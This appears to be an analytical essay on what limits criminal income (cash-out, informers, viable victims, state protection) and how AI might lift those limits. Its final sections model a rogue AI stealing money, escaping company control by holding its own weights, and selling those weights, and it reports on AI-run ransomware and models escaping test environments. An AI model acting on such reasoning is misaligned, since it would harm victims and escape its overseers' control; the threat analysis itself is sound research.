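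Research on other kinds of online crime has repeatedly found that getting paid is harder to expand than the crime. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues studied the whole business of spam advertising, from the junk email to the delivery of the goods. Spammers could easily replace websites and computers, but finding a new bank was much harder, and a handful of banks processed the card payments for about 95% of the spam-advertised pharmaceuticals, fake luxury goods and software.

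Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley made a similar argument about stolen bank passwords in *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012). Banks can usually reverse a transfer out of a hacked account. Thieves therefore depend on money mules, people who receive the stolen money and pass it on in a form the bank can't reverse. When the bank takes the first transfer back, the mule bears the loss. Florêncio and Herley concluded that mules are the bottleneck, and that stealing more passwords doesn't help a gang with too few mules. Their argument concerns US consumer accounts, where the law makes banks refund victims. It applies less well to cryptocurrency transfers, which nobody can reverse.

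He and Loh (2026), in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, turn this pattern into a general rule they call the Fraudster's Trilemma. Both work on fraud prevention at Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Southeast Asia. They argue that organised fraudsters can't have all three of these at once:

- scale, with many attacks in a short time
- low cost
- cash-out spread over many separate accounts or people

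Once a gang has built its tools, each additional fake account costs less. But each additional cash-out account needs its own identity check, and the gang has to recruit each additional mule separately, so the cost per account doesn't fall with scale and may even rise. A gang that wants scale and low costs therefore ends up sending its money through a few cash-out points.

A simple example shows how much this limits the gains from cheaper attacks. Suppose a gang takes $100, spends $10 on attacks and loses $30 to cash-out. It keeps $60. If attacks became free, it would keep $70, only 17% more. To keep much more than that it would have to steal more, and then the number of exits becomes the limit:

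K = (1 − f) × min(T, Q)

Here K is the revenue the gang keeps in a given period, T is the stolen money that escapes freezing, Q is the most the gang's launderers and buyers will handle in that period, and f is the share lost to fees and poor prices. As long as T stays below Q, stealing twice as much doubles the gang's income. Above Q, further thefts only add to the coins waiting for a buyer. If $33 million a day were the limit for the Binance thieves, Q would be about $1 billion a month, and they would already have stolen three and a half months' worth.

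The evidence for the trilemma is fairly thin. He and Loh tested a fraud detector built on it against two real cases at their company. In a case of promotional-offer abuse, the detector found more than 99% of the known fraudsters, as expected if they had concentrated their cash-out. In a case of stolen credit cards, it could find only the 56% or so who showed the warning sign it relied on. Two cases on one company's platform are too few to establish a general rule about organised crime, and He and Loh present the trilemma as a formal version of what earlier studies had found. Those studies are better evidence, although they are more than a decade old.

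He and Loh also say their rule may fail where criminals can avoid identity checks, which makes cash-out easier to scale. Their two examples are cryptocurrency businesses with lax controls and automated resale of digital goods. So the rule is weakest for the crimes that matter most here. The growth of fraud also suggests that cash-out can scale. Losses reported to the FBI rose fivefold in five years, and fraudsters presumably wouldn't have kept expanding if they couldn't use the money. Cash-out may limit a gang over a few months but not a whole market over several years, because new launderers have time to set up. Whether AI could speed that up is a separate question.

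### Buying things with stolen money

Thieves can sometimes skip cash-out because some sellers accept stablecoins. White cites a 2025 report by the international team that monitors sanctions on North Korea, which found that the country had used stablecoins in deals for military equipment and for raw materials such as copper, which is used to make munitions.

This is good evidence that kept revenue can exceed what a thief sells for ordinary money. It is unclear how much North Korea buys this way. Paying directly doesn't remove the risk of freezing, because the issuer can block a stablecoin in the seller's hands as easily as in the thief's, and a seller who knows that will want a higher price. Arms dealers and metal traders who do business with a sanctioned state are used to such risks. A company that rents out computers, the thing an illicit AI operation would most want to buy, has other customers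 and much more to lose.

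## Why criminal enterprises stop growing

Most criminal enterprises are small. Freezing funds and slow cash-out reduce what thieves keep, but they don't explain the small size. Up to 85 extortion groups share a ransomware market of about $900 million a year, and hundreds of scam centres share the income from organised fraud. In a legal trade, a few firms would often have bought out or undercut the rest.

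### Illegality keeps firms small

The economist Peter Reuter offered the best-known explanation. In the 1970s American officials believed that the Mafia controlled New York's bookmaking, loansharking and "numbers", an illegal lottery. For *Disorganized Crime* (1983), Reuter studied police files and confiscated records and interviewed police, prosecutors and informants. He found many small, short-lived businesses competing with one another in these markets. One group of bookmakers tried to fix prices and failed because it couldn't find and threaten all its rivals.

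Reuter set out the reasons in *The Organization of Illegal Markets*, a 1985 essay for the US National Institute of Justice. Police often let a minor offender go in return for evidence against a more important one, so every employee is a possible witness against the boss. If each worker has a 2% chance of informing in a given year, independently of the others, a gang of ten has an 82% chance (0.98^10) of getting through the year without an informer, and a gang of 100 has a 13% chance. The boss can pay workers extra for loyalty or frighten them, but frightened workers also want more pay because the boss might punish the wrong person.

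Criminals can't sue accomplices who cheat them, either. For example, the operators of the ransomware brand ALPHV kept money they owed their affiliates.

Reuter thinks the lack of outside finance may matter most. Banks lend to companies because they can read audited accounts and seize property if a company doesn't repay. An illegal business has no audited accounts, partly because the auditor would know enough to be an ideal informant. It therefore has to fund its growth from its own profits, usually within the founder's career, since a buyer couldn't be sure that staff and customers would stay. Advertising is also risky, because a brand name helps the police as well as customers.

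Some of this fits online crime well. Reuter noticed that illegal businesses often buy services from outsiders instead of hiring staff, as marijuana importers did with independent pilots. Ransomware operators similarly lease their software to affiliates. Access to finance matters less. Reuter thought that heroin importers hardly needed loans, since one successful deal could double their capital, and a thief who empties an exchange needs them even less. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) reports an investigator's estimate that a 15-person scam operation in Vietnam costs less than $4,000 to start. Thieves also have no customers, so a ban on advertising doesn't limit them.

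Reuter compares an illegal business with the legal one that would replace it. This comparison explains why criminal firms tend to be smaller than legal ones, but it doesn't give a maximum size. In *Organized Crime*, Reuter and Tonry (2020) still say that organised crime groups "are not enormously profitable". That may be right about most groups, but it is hard to reconcile with North Korea's thefts or the billions in bitcoin that American prosecutors want to take from Chen Zhi.

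### Too few victims worth the effort

Cormac Herley, who argued with Dinei Florêncio that money mules are the bottleneck in password theft, has also studied how attackers choose victims. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, separates attacks by how their costs grow. A mass attack such as spam costs little more when it reaches twice as many people. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so reaching twice as many costs twice as much. In both cases the income is

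R = N × Y × V

where N is the number of people attacked, Y the share who pay and V the average payment.

Targeted attacks reach far fewer people than mass attacks. One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. At the American minimum wage, that would pay for an hour of work on each of 386 people. Targeted attackers therefore need victims with far more money than average, and a way to identify them. Herley says that under 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. That figure looks too low, but the argument holds as long as wealth is concentrated.

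Rich people aren't necessarily good targets, however. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls a target viable if attacking it actually yields money. Attackers can't see who is viable, and each wrong guess costs them effort. Attacking everybody pays only if

d > C / (G + C)

where d is the viable share of the population, C the cost of a failed attempt and G the net gain from a successful one. If 1% of people are viable, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

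Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 would pay $10,000 each, and that each attempt costs $1,000. Attacking everyone would cost $100 million and bring in $10 million. The attacker can instead rank people by how promising they look and start at the top. In one of Herley's examples, a person who would pay outranks one who wouldn't 90% of the time. The table uses that ranking and Herley's assumption that the scores follow two overlapping bell curves.

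| Attempts | People who pay | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 266 | $2.66 million | $1.66 million |
| 2,000 | 374 | $3.74 million | $1.74 million |
| 4,000 | 502 | $5.02 million | $1.02 million |

Doubling the attempts from 1,000 to 2,000 raises income by 41% but profit by only 5%. Doubling again to 4,000 raises income by 34% but cuts profit by 41%, because each additional attempt goes to a worse prospect. If attempts were free, the attacker would try all 100,000 people and take $10 million, less than four times the income from the first 1,000 attempts.

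The model also implies that a small change in victims' behaviour can do a lot of damage to the attacker. If one person in ten were viable and costs stayed the same, the most profitable strategy would yield about 8,200 paying victims, compared with about 340 at one in a hundred. A tenfold fall in the number of viable people cuts the number who pay 24-fold because only the most promising people are still worth trying.

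Competition reduces profits further. If two attackers with the same ranking try the same 1,000 people, and each victim pays only once, they share 266 payments. Each attacker's profit falls from $1.66 million to $0.33 million. This is the worst case, because real rivals won't have identical lists. Herley thinks such overlap helps explain why many attacks pay badly. Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* reports an estimate by Herley and Florêncio that the average phisher, who tricks people into giving up passwords, made hundreds of dollars a year. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley cites a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

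Organised fraud now takes tens of billions a year, contrary to Herley's doubts about "easy billions" in cybercrime. Much of it comes from long conversations with individual victims, which Herley considered too laborious to scale. Scam centres made these conversations profitable by targeting people with savings and forcing trafficked workers to do the talking. Herley seems to have been right that effort per victim was the obstacle, but to have overestimated how hard it would be to overcome.

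### Success brings a reaction

Success can also reduce a criminal's later opportunities. Herley points out that mass attacks are easy to notice, so they attract competitors and better defences. Reuter makes a similar point about violence. A fearsome reputation can help a gang get its way more easily, but it may also make the gang the police's first target.

Suppose a gang has a 5% chance of being shut down each year if it takes $10 million a year, and a 50% chance if it takes $100 million. On average, it would last 20 years at the smaller size and two years at the larger one, and collect $200 million either way. Growing would only bring the money sooner, though an illicit AI operation that needed money early might still choose to grow. Nobody has measured how quickly the risk rises with income.

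North Korea's move into cryptocurrency was partly a response to such a reaction. According to Recorded Future's *Crypto Country* (2023), North Korean hackers first stole from banks by hijacking SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions. The thefts drew heavy attention from international authorities, and banks spent more on defence, which made them harder to rob. The hackers shifted to cryptocurrency during its 2017 boom.

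Each theft leaves governments with less to threaten North Korea with. The Korea Times' *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026) reports that, after the Binance theft, Washington urged all UN members to enforce existing sanctions. South Korea was considering its own cyber sanctions but had not decided.

The scam industry has provoked a much wider range of responses. American and British authorities imposed sanctions on Chen Zhi's conglomerate, according to DW, and the United States set up a Scam Center Strike Force in November 2025. Thailand went furthest and, during its border conflict with Cambodia, bombed several casino and hotel complexes that it said were scam centres, according to CSIS's *From Fraud to the Frontlines*. Thai officials also said Cambodian forces were using the sites, which others dispute, so the bombing was probably not only a response to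 fraud.

### What a protecting state changes

Reuter allowed that an illegal business could grow large in one situation, where a police force has sole authority over an area. The police can then arrest everyone except one chosen operator and take a share of the profits. Reuter's example is illegal bookmaking in Miami, where criminals used the police to license bookmakers and collect money from them. In most American cities by the 1980s, several agencies had overlapping powers, so bribing one of them didn't protect a business from the others.

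The same reasoning applies to countries, because a national government usually has sole police authority inside its borders. If the government protects a gang, informers have no useful authority to report it to, and the gang can invest in buildings and training without expecting a raid. Government protection therefore loosens the limits that come from police and accomplices, but the gang still has to get victims to pay and find buyers for stolen coins.

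North Korea fits this well, since the state employs the thieves and they have become the largest enterprise in their line of crime. But the hackers had the same protection when they stole far less, so it can't explain why the thefts grew when they did. The state also can't protect the stolen money abroad. Foreign companies froze a large part of the Binance coins, and a month after the theft the launderers were still only getting closer to cashing out some of the rest, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026). Many ransomware gangs also work from Russia, which doesn't hand them over to Western police, but their income has levelled off, as we would expect if victims' refusal to pay is their main limit.

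The scam centres are a better test, because their protection has weakened. Loughlin (2025) argues that Cambodia's compounds "could not have thrived without high-level protection". Politically connected businessmen owned the sites, the state gave foreign operators citizenship and honours, and officials quietly dropped investigations. The industry flourished for more than half a decade before Cambodia, under pressure from the United States and China, began a year-long crackdown in July 2025.

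The crackdown emptied many buildings, but the industry survived. Amnesty International found 86 compounds in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). The government had intervened at only 24 of them. Some of the increase may be due to compounds splitting up or Amnesty searching more thoroughly. Le reports that bosses moved into hotels and apartments, in Cambodia and abroad, and kept recruiting experienced staff.

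In 2026, one group moved its equipment from Cambodia to a hotel in Vietnam. Vietnamese police charged 89 people in October and estimate that the group had stolen nearly $2 million. An average large scam centre seems to earn $40 million or more a year. So losing protection probably makes fraud enterprises smaller, as Reuter's argument implies, but there is little sign yet that it shrinks the market.

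The test is imperfect because Cambodia withdrew its protection from some compounds but not from their owners. The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) reports hardly any arrests of the well-connected people whom the United States has linked to the industry. Julia Dickson, a researcher at CSIS, told the Miami Herald that most of the crackdowns looked "quite performative", and that officials were perhaps warning key people before raids. Arresting the owners as well could have quite different results.

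### Five limits compared

The explanations so far and the evidence on cash-out suggest five limits on what a criminal enterprise can earn. Each would leave different evidence.

| Limit | Crimes it binds most | What would show that it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and skill | Fraud that needs long conversations; thefts that need rare expertise | Income rises roughly in step with the number of able workers, and gangs pay heavily to recruit them |
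| Worthwhile victims | Ransomware; mass fraud | More attempts bring in little more money, and income per attempt falls |
| Trust among accomplices | Ransomware franchises; large scam businesses without protection | Groups break up after betrayals or infiltration even though victims would still pay |
| Cash-out | Very large cryptocurrency thefts; theft from bank accounts | Stolen assets pile up unsold, or launderers charge more for larger sums |
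| Reaction by states and defenders | Well-known ransomware brands; scam centres that lose protection; repeated theft from the same kind of target | Income falls after a raid or new defences, with no fall in attempts, and criminals move elsewhere |

A shortage of suitable workers does seem to limit fraud. Le describes an advertisement from October 2026 offering $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a model to work in Pakistan, probably on video calls with victims of romance scams. One month's pay is nearly three times the country's annual per capita income. A gang with plenty of suitable workers would have no reason to offer that much.

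Ransomware gangs seem to be limited by the number of victims who will pay rather than by labour, since extra attacks in 2025 brought in little or no extra money. Their income fell in 2024 even though the number of incidents barely changed, which suggests that the responses of states and defenders limit them too.

Very large thefts avoid most of these obstacles. The victim doesn't have to agree to pay, and a government that protects its hackers removes much of the risk of betrayal. Freezing stolen funds reduces only what the thieves keep, so the total stolen has kept growing as North Korea has found larger balances to steal.

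The contrast may not last, because defenders could still be catching up. If exchanges respond to the Binance theft by leaving much less money within thieves' reach, the largest thefts should shrink even if they become more skilful.

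## What automation has changed so far, and which limits it could lift

Criminals use AI more every year, but there is little evidence that it has raised their income outside fraud. AI mostly saves labour, and labour is only one of the five limits on what a criminal enterprise can earn. Cheaper labour doesn't by itself make victims more willing to pay or stolen coins easier to sell.

TRM Labs' index of AI use in cryptocurrency crime stood at 54 out of 100 in August 2026, up 40% in a year, according to The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026). That rise implies a score of about 39 in 2025, and Crowdfund Insider's *AI Tools Increasingly Being Leveraged to Enable Crypto Crime* gives about 28 for 2024. Scammers account for most of the increase. TRM calls their use of AI "mature" and that of hackers and ransomware gangs "emerging". TRM describes the result as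 a faster and larger criminal ecosystem, but "not an entirely new" one.

The index measures how much criminals use AI, not what they earn from it. A gang that had a chatbot write all its messages and made no extra money would still raise the score. The figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, from October 2026, has the same problem. A link to AI could mean that AI ran the whole attack or only corrected the spelling in a ransom note. Ransomware income had no clear trend through 2025, so whatever AI the gangs were using by then hadn't raised the total.

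### What criminals tell each other

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, looked for evidence in criminals' own conversations. They used a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels where people discuss hacking and fraud, and searched it for terms such as "GPT" and "vibe coding" (getting an AI to write software from plain-language requests). They kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. A program sorted the threads by topic. Two researchers read about 3,200 of them closely, and one of them also went through more than 20,000 other discussions.

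The title names two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person can run AI agents that do the work of a criminal gang. In "vibercrime", AI helps with coding and lets more beginners in, but the business changes little. The forums showed less change than either. Experienced coders saved some time. Beginners got little from AI and mostly stuck to ready-made scripts, which are free or cheap. AI made the most difference in trades that already relied on automation, such as spam websites, social media bots and some kinds of romance scam.

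A second sample of 175,290 forum threads, running to July 2026, showed wider use of AI but no large profits from it. Coding assistants had become common, though only people who could already program used them well. Forum members often announced a product they had finished with AI, then complained that nobody would pay for it. Some were supplementing their fraud income with low-paid manual work.

The study covers only forums that anyone can join, which leaves out private groups and government hackers. The researchers reply that a real breakthrough would have produced a trade in tools and guides on the open forums, as earlier innovations did. That argument is reasonable for small-time criminals but weaker for the highest earners, because anyone with a very profitable technique has good reason to keep quiet about it. So the study is good evidence about the bottom of the market but provides little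 evidence about North Korea, which took most of the cryptocurrency that hackers stole in 2026.

### Labour in fraud

Cheap labour should matter most in fraud. According to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*, a scam network used to need trained staff who could keep up a conversation for weeks in the victim's language, which limited how many victims it could work on at once. The article argues that generative AI removed this limit.

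The main evidence is a Chainalysis comparison, reported by Investment Executive, between known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency and other scam operations.

| | Linked to AI vendors | Not linked |
|---|---|---|
| Average income per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
| Transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* and others report this as AI-assisted scams earning 4.5 times as much. But the figures are averages for two groups of scammers that may have differed before either used AI.

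Chainalysis found that scam operations that buy AI tools earn more than those that don't, but this gap could exist even if AI did nothing for scammers. Suppose large operations earn $5 million each and small ones $500,000, and that 60% of the operations that buy AI tools are large, compared with 5% of the rest. The buyers would then average $3.2 million and the others $725,000, which is almost exactly the gap Chainalysis found. Large operations probably do buy more tools of every kind.

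But the "not linked" group includes scammers who paid for AI by card or used a free chatbot, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Chainalysis also sells software for investigating these scams, so it benefits when they look more dangerous. The true multiple is probably above 1 and below 4.5, but the comparison can't narrow it further. Tracking the same operations before and after they bought the tools would be a much better test.

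AI-linked operations had nine times as many transfers a day as others but only 4.5 times the income. If both kinds of operation last about equally long, each AI-linked transfer brought in about half as much. The Next Web takes the figures to mean that AI-linked scams also persuade a larger share of the people they reach, but nobody has published how many people they reached. The lower income per transfer looks more like what happened to ransomware gangs in 2025, when many more attacks brought in little or no more money.

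Chainalysis also found that the average scam payment rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025, and partly attributes the increase to AI. But if AI-linked operations collect less per transfer, as in the comparison, having more of them should lower the average, so something else must be raising it. Scammers may have moved on to richer victims.

Software doesn't seem to have replaced the people who talk to victims, because scam centres show no clear sign of shedding staff. Amnesty International counted more compounds in Cambodia in 2026 than a year earlier, and in October a recruiter was still offering thousands of dollars a month for a human model. On the forums, some members said that automated personas are easy to spot and that clients will pay extra for a real person. AI seems to let each worker handle more victims, but the number of workers still limits how many victims a centre can handle.

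### Skill in hacking

In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) built a laboratory ransomware prototype that language models direct from start to finish, and estimated model fees of about $0.70 per run. The saving is small compared with a ransom, and gangs already spend little on getting into networks.

An AI agent has since done something similar to a real victim. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) describes JadePuffer, which the security firm Sysdig calls the first ransomware attack that an AI agent planned and carried out from start to finish. CNN Indonesia's *Minim Tangan Manusia, Ransomware AI Bisa Serang Korban Sendiri* (2026) adds that human hackers helped prepare it. JadePuffer shows that an agent can do the work, but not that victims will pay an agent more readily than they pay a gang.

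The best figures on what AI agents could steal by skill alone come from tests on smart contracts, which pay out money automatically. In *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025), the AI company Anthropic tested ten models on copies of 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. The models robbed 207 of them, taking a simulated $550 million. Their training data probably described some of the original thefts. From contracts that thieves had robbed only after the training data ended, the best models took a simulated $4.6 million.

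Those contracts had all turned out to be worth robbing, so the researchers also tested models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Two models each found the same two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. One of them would have made $218 after $3,476 in fees. Newer models will find more flaws and cost less to run, so an agent could make more than that now, but most of those contracts apparently offered nothing worth taking.

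### AI in North Korea's thefts

The clearest official case of AI in a large theft is FaceStealer, a campaign in which North Korean hackers used video calls to impersonate people their victims knew. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Disrupt North Korea’s Massive Theft of Cryptocurrency* (November 2026) called the campaign "super intelligence-enabled", but it involved less AI than that label suggests, because the term here covers ordinary tools such as video generators. The campaign took more than $400 million in 18 months, or about $270 million a year, which is more than any ransomware brand is known to have averaged.

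According to the FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026), the hackers have begun to make deepfakes, mostly of well-known people in the cryptocurrency business. But they still rely "overwhelmingly" on genuine recordings of earlier victims, more than 900 of which the FBI seized. Most of the $400 million the hackers stole in a year and a half belongs in the baseline of what people can steal without AI. If deepfakes accounted for a tenth of it, which is only a guess, AI would have contributed $40 million.

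Binance's investigators reported on 3 November that the thieves had misused one of the exchange's internal AI tools nine days before they took the coins, according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026). Hughes and colleagues had listed companies' internal AI systems as a possible new weak point, though they found nobody on the forums discussing a practical way to exploit one. If such misuse becomes common, victims' own AI systems may add more to criminal income than the AI tools criminals use themselves.

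It is unknown whether the thieves also used AI. Experts who spoke to Bloomberg suspect they did, because recent attacks have become more complex and precise (Constantin, 2026, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*). But attacks by a human team that was improving without AI would show the same change.

Saving labour would hardly change the profit on a theft this large. Binance suspects that the operation began as early as June. If 50 people had worked on it for five months at $200,000 a year each, they would have cost about $4 million, or less than 0.1% of the amount stolen. AI would matter more by allowing more attempts. Binance says it blocked 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, and one got through. Ten times as many attempts would produce ten successes if the odds stayed the same, but the first success would prompt the exchange to change its defences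 and would leave less to steal.

### Expert forecasts

Experts expect AI to increase the harm from most kinds of cyberattack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine attack scenarios. For one of them, nine security specialists gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Language models simulating experts produced the estimates for all nine, and a human specialist checked them for implausible values. Each estimate depends on how well AI performs on two tests of hacking skill, so the forecasts can rise as AI improves.

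In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of late 2025 raised the expected harm. An AI that could reliably do everything in the two tests would raise it considerably more, and that case is probably the better guide to 2026. The specialists disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more as the test tasks got harder. The language models usually predicted less uplift than the specialists did. The report advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers.

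The forecasts help show how uplift builds up. Expected harm is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. In the forecasts, no single factor accounted for most of the increase. As an invented example, if AI raised each factor by 25%, expected harm would rise by 144%, since 1.25^4 is 2.44.

The last factor may hardly change for ransom income, because the specialists thought a victim's means limit the ransom more than the attacker's skill does. If that factor stays fixed, the same improvements would raise income by 95%. The other three factors can also reduce one another's effect, since extra attackers making extra attempts end up pursuing the same companies. A forecast that multiplies the factors without allowing for this will be too high.

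### Would cheaper attempts bring in more victims?

AI should expand the pool of victims mainly by making it profitable to target people who weren't worth the effort before. In the earlier example based on Herley's model, the attacker makes at most about $1.75 million when each attempt costs $1,000. At the laboratory figure of $0.70 per attempt, trying all 100,000 people would cost $70,000 and leave a profit of $9.93 million.

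So cutting the cost of an attempt by a factor of more than 1,400 raises profit by a factor of 5.7. At that point all 1,000 viable people have paid, so further savings add almost nothing. The real gain would be smaller if several attackers approached the same people with the same tools.

Hughes and colleagues point out that shared languages still shape criminal markets, and that good translation could let scammers reach people whom few of them can currently talk to. This is one of the more convincing ways AI could increase total fraud income, because it doesn't depend on taking more money from the same victims.

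AI also reduces the number of people that scammers and spammers can make money from. Romance scammers on the forums complain that some of their likely victims now talk to chatbots instead, and that people have seen so much generated content that they are warier of strangers. Spam websites earn less because Google answers more questions itself, and their owners respond by producing even more pages. Forum members are not neutral judges of why their businesses are struggling, but people in several trades report the same pattern of more output and lower returns.

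For ransomware, the limit looks hard to lift. AI might help a gang find companies with no backups or estimate more precisely what each one can afford, but it doesn't make a gang's promise to delete stolen files more believable.

### Fewer accomplices

AI could loosen the trust limit by making gangs smaller. Under the earlier assumption about informers, a gang that used AI to shrink from 100 people to ten would raise its chance of getting through a year without an informer from 13% to 82%. Smaller gangs also have fewer people to pay and fewer who could leave with the money.

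There is little sign yet of AI agents running the logistics of a criminal business. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of the idea on the forums, and no market for such services. They consider logistics a bigger obstacle to growth than coding, so a change there would matter most. Ransomware franchises would be the ones to watch, because LockBit's affiliates take 80% of each ransom. An operator that could replace affiliates with agents would earn five times as much per ransom, even if victims paid the same amount.

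### Moving the money

Greig (2026), in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, reports that several security firms said after the theft that North Korea and others were using new automated methods to launder stolen coins. People still seem to matter at the end of the process. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers for the security firm DTEX, said the group behind the theft usually passes stolen funds straight to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage.

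Automation can move coins faster, but it can't create buyers for them. If an AI had doubled the rate at which the Binance thieves were laundering bitcoin in mid-November, they would have needed 54 days instead of 108 to launder the unfrozen coins, and they would have ended up with about the same amount.

Forum members discuss using generated images to pass identity checks, but mostly as speculation. If that worked reliably, it would weaken the rule that cash-out doesn't scale. Banks would then have a strong reason to stop accepting a picture as proof of identity.

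### Defenders automate too

Defenders can use AI too, which could limit how much it increases criminal income. In the smart contract test, checking 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, or about $1.22 each. A contract's owner can run the same check before putting any money in, and so has the first chance to find a flaw. Owners lose that advantage once contracts are in use, since many of them can't be changed.

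Speed can also help both thieves and the companies that freeze stolen funds. After the Binance theft, an automated thief might have left the stablecoin issuers less to freeze in the first 40 minutes, while an automated issuer might have frozen more.

AI companies' safeguards are a further defence, and Hughes and colleagues think they work better than critics say. After late 2024, forum members complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually worked for between a few days and a week. Freely downloadable models have weaker safeguards, but forum members found them slower and less capable. A determined group can still get past the safeguards, but they mainly make large-scale crime harder, which is what matters for the market's total income.

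AI also weakens some defences. Security software has long caught mass fraud by looking for repeated text and behaviour, but AI can make every message different. Nobody seems to have directly measured whether AI helps fraudsters or defenders more.

The available totals don't show attackers gaining an advantage over defenders. Fraud losses reported to the FBI grew by 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025, while TRM's index of AI use rose from about 28 to about 39. If AI had lifted the main limit on fraud, growth in losses should have sped up. Ransomware income was flat over the same period. But the fraud and ransomware figures end in 2025, before JadePuffer and the models of 2026, so they are better evidence about the AI of two years ago than about what criminals can use now.

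### When the AI keeps the money

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who use AI as a tool. In an illicit AI operation, the AI itself would be the thief, so the record of human criminals with chatbots is a poor guide to how that would go. Hughes and colleagues say that scenarios in which an AI breaks loose and seizes resources "seem to be science fiction", but they acknowledge that a few unreleased models have escaped their test environments. Forum posts can't settle the matter, because the people writing them want money for themselves.

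An AI working for itself would avoid some obstacles. The safeguards that frustrate forum members are meant to make a model refuse their requests, but a misaligned system carrying out its own plan to steal would have no request to refuse. If it also controlled its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, no company could close its account. It would pay no wages, and in ransomware it would not have to share the proceeds with affiliates.

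Replacing human accomplices with copies of one AI system would also change the risk of betrayal. People decide separately whether to inform, so each additional accomplice raises the risk. Copies might be so alike that all of them stay loyal or none do. If each accomplice had a 2% chance of informing in a year, a hundred people would have a 13% chance of getting through the year without an informer, while a hundred such copies would have a 98% chance. In the other 2% of cases, the whole operation would collapse at once. Investigators who seized one copy could also study it to learn what the others were likely to do, which is impossible with a human suspect.

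Other obstacles would be worse for an AI. In several FaceStealer cases the hackers waited months, sometimes more than a year, for a victim's balance to grow before taking it. An illicit AI operation with no state behind it would struggle to wait that long. Human gangs can live in a friendly country where Western police can't reach them, but software needs a data centre, and few governments would knowingly shelter a system that nobody controlled.

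An AI might still need launderers to turn cryptocurrency into cash, and they would have less to fear from cheating it than from cheating North Korea. Some sellers of computing power may accept cryptocurrency directly, and the more that do, the less the AI would need launderers. So the AI would gain most in crimes where labour and accomplices take a large share of the income, such as ransomware franchises and scam centres, and least in very large thefts, where labour costs almost nothing and turning the proceeds into cash is the main difficulty.

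### Pools that human criminals barely touch

An AI might earn more than today's criminals by taking money they ignore because the sums are too small to be worth a person's time. The contract test, for example, turned up about $1.30 per contract checked. At that rate, a million contracts would yield $1.3 million, which is a good income for one hacker but trivial for an enterprise.

Some of the small money-making schemes on the forums, such as selling generated e-books, bring in a few hundred dollars a week, but most people who try them fail. Ten thousand more schemes would have to earn $300 a week each to make $156 million a year, about as much as a leading ransomware brand. That is unlikely, because they would compete mainly with each other, and the forums are already full of complaints that there are too many.

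Hackers could steal more by attacking widely used software. The FBI warns that the FaceStealer hackers have also targeted the volunteers who maintain free software that other programs depend on, and nearly succeeded once in 2026. One compromised maintainer could expose millions of users. Human hackers have already begun to try this, but AI could make many more attempts than they can.

The most valuable thing a rogue AI could sell may be its own weights. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, imagine a company, Alpha, that spends a trillion dollars training an AI called Alice, which then escapes. Alpha has between 100 and a million times as much money and equipment as Alice, so Alice would need a long time to catch up through theft or trade. But Alice has its own weights, which account for a large part of Alpha's value. The essay compares Alice to an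 employee who leaves a hedge fund with its secret trading strategies. The employee's savings are only 0.01% of the fund's value, but the strategies are worth perhaps 10% of it.

Alice could sell the weights to Beta, a rival that would otherwise have to train its own system. The price depends on what Beta could earn, and competition reduces that because Alpha would have to cut its prices. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on Alice would be worth one to three times the training cost, that competition would halve the available profit, and that Beta would win 10% to 50% of the market. At the low end,

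$1 trillion × 0.5 × 0.1 = $50 billion

and at the high end,

$3 trillion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $750 billion.

The essay puts the top of the range at $1.5 trillion, but that figure includes only one of the two halvings. Applying both gives $750 billion. Either amount is far more than any criminal has ever stolen.

Much of this comes from the trillion-dollar training cost. The estimate scales with that cost, so a system that cost $1 billion to train would be worth between $50 million and $750 million to the rival. Those figures are roughly what the ransomware gang Akira makes in a good year and half of what was stolen from Bybit.

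Competition could also lower the price much further than Xu and Shulman assume. In the comments, Ben Pace noted that two sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price reaches the cost of production. Xu agreed that theory predicts this and that copying software costs very little, but had found no data on how far prices fall in practice. If competition destroyed 90% of the profit instead of half, the trillion-dollar example would give $10 billion to $150 billion, and the billion-dollar one $10 million to $150 million.

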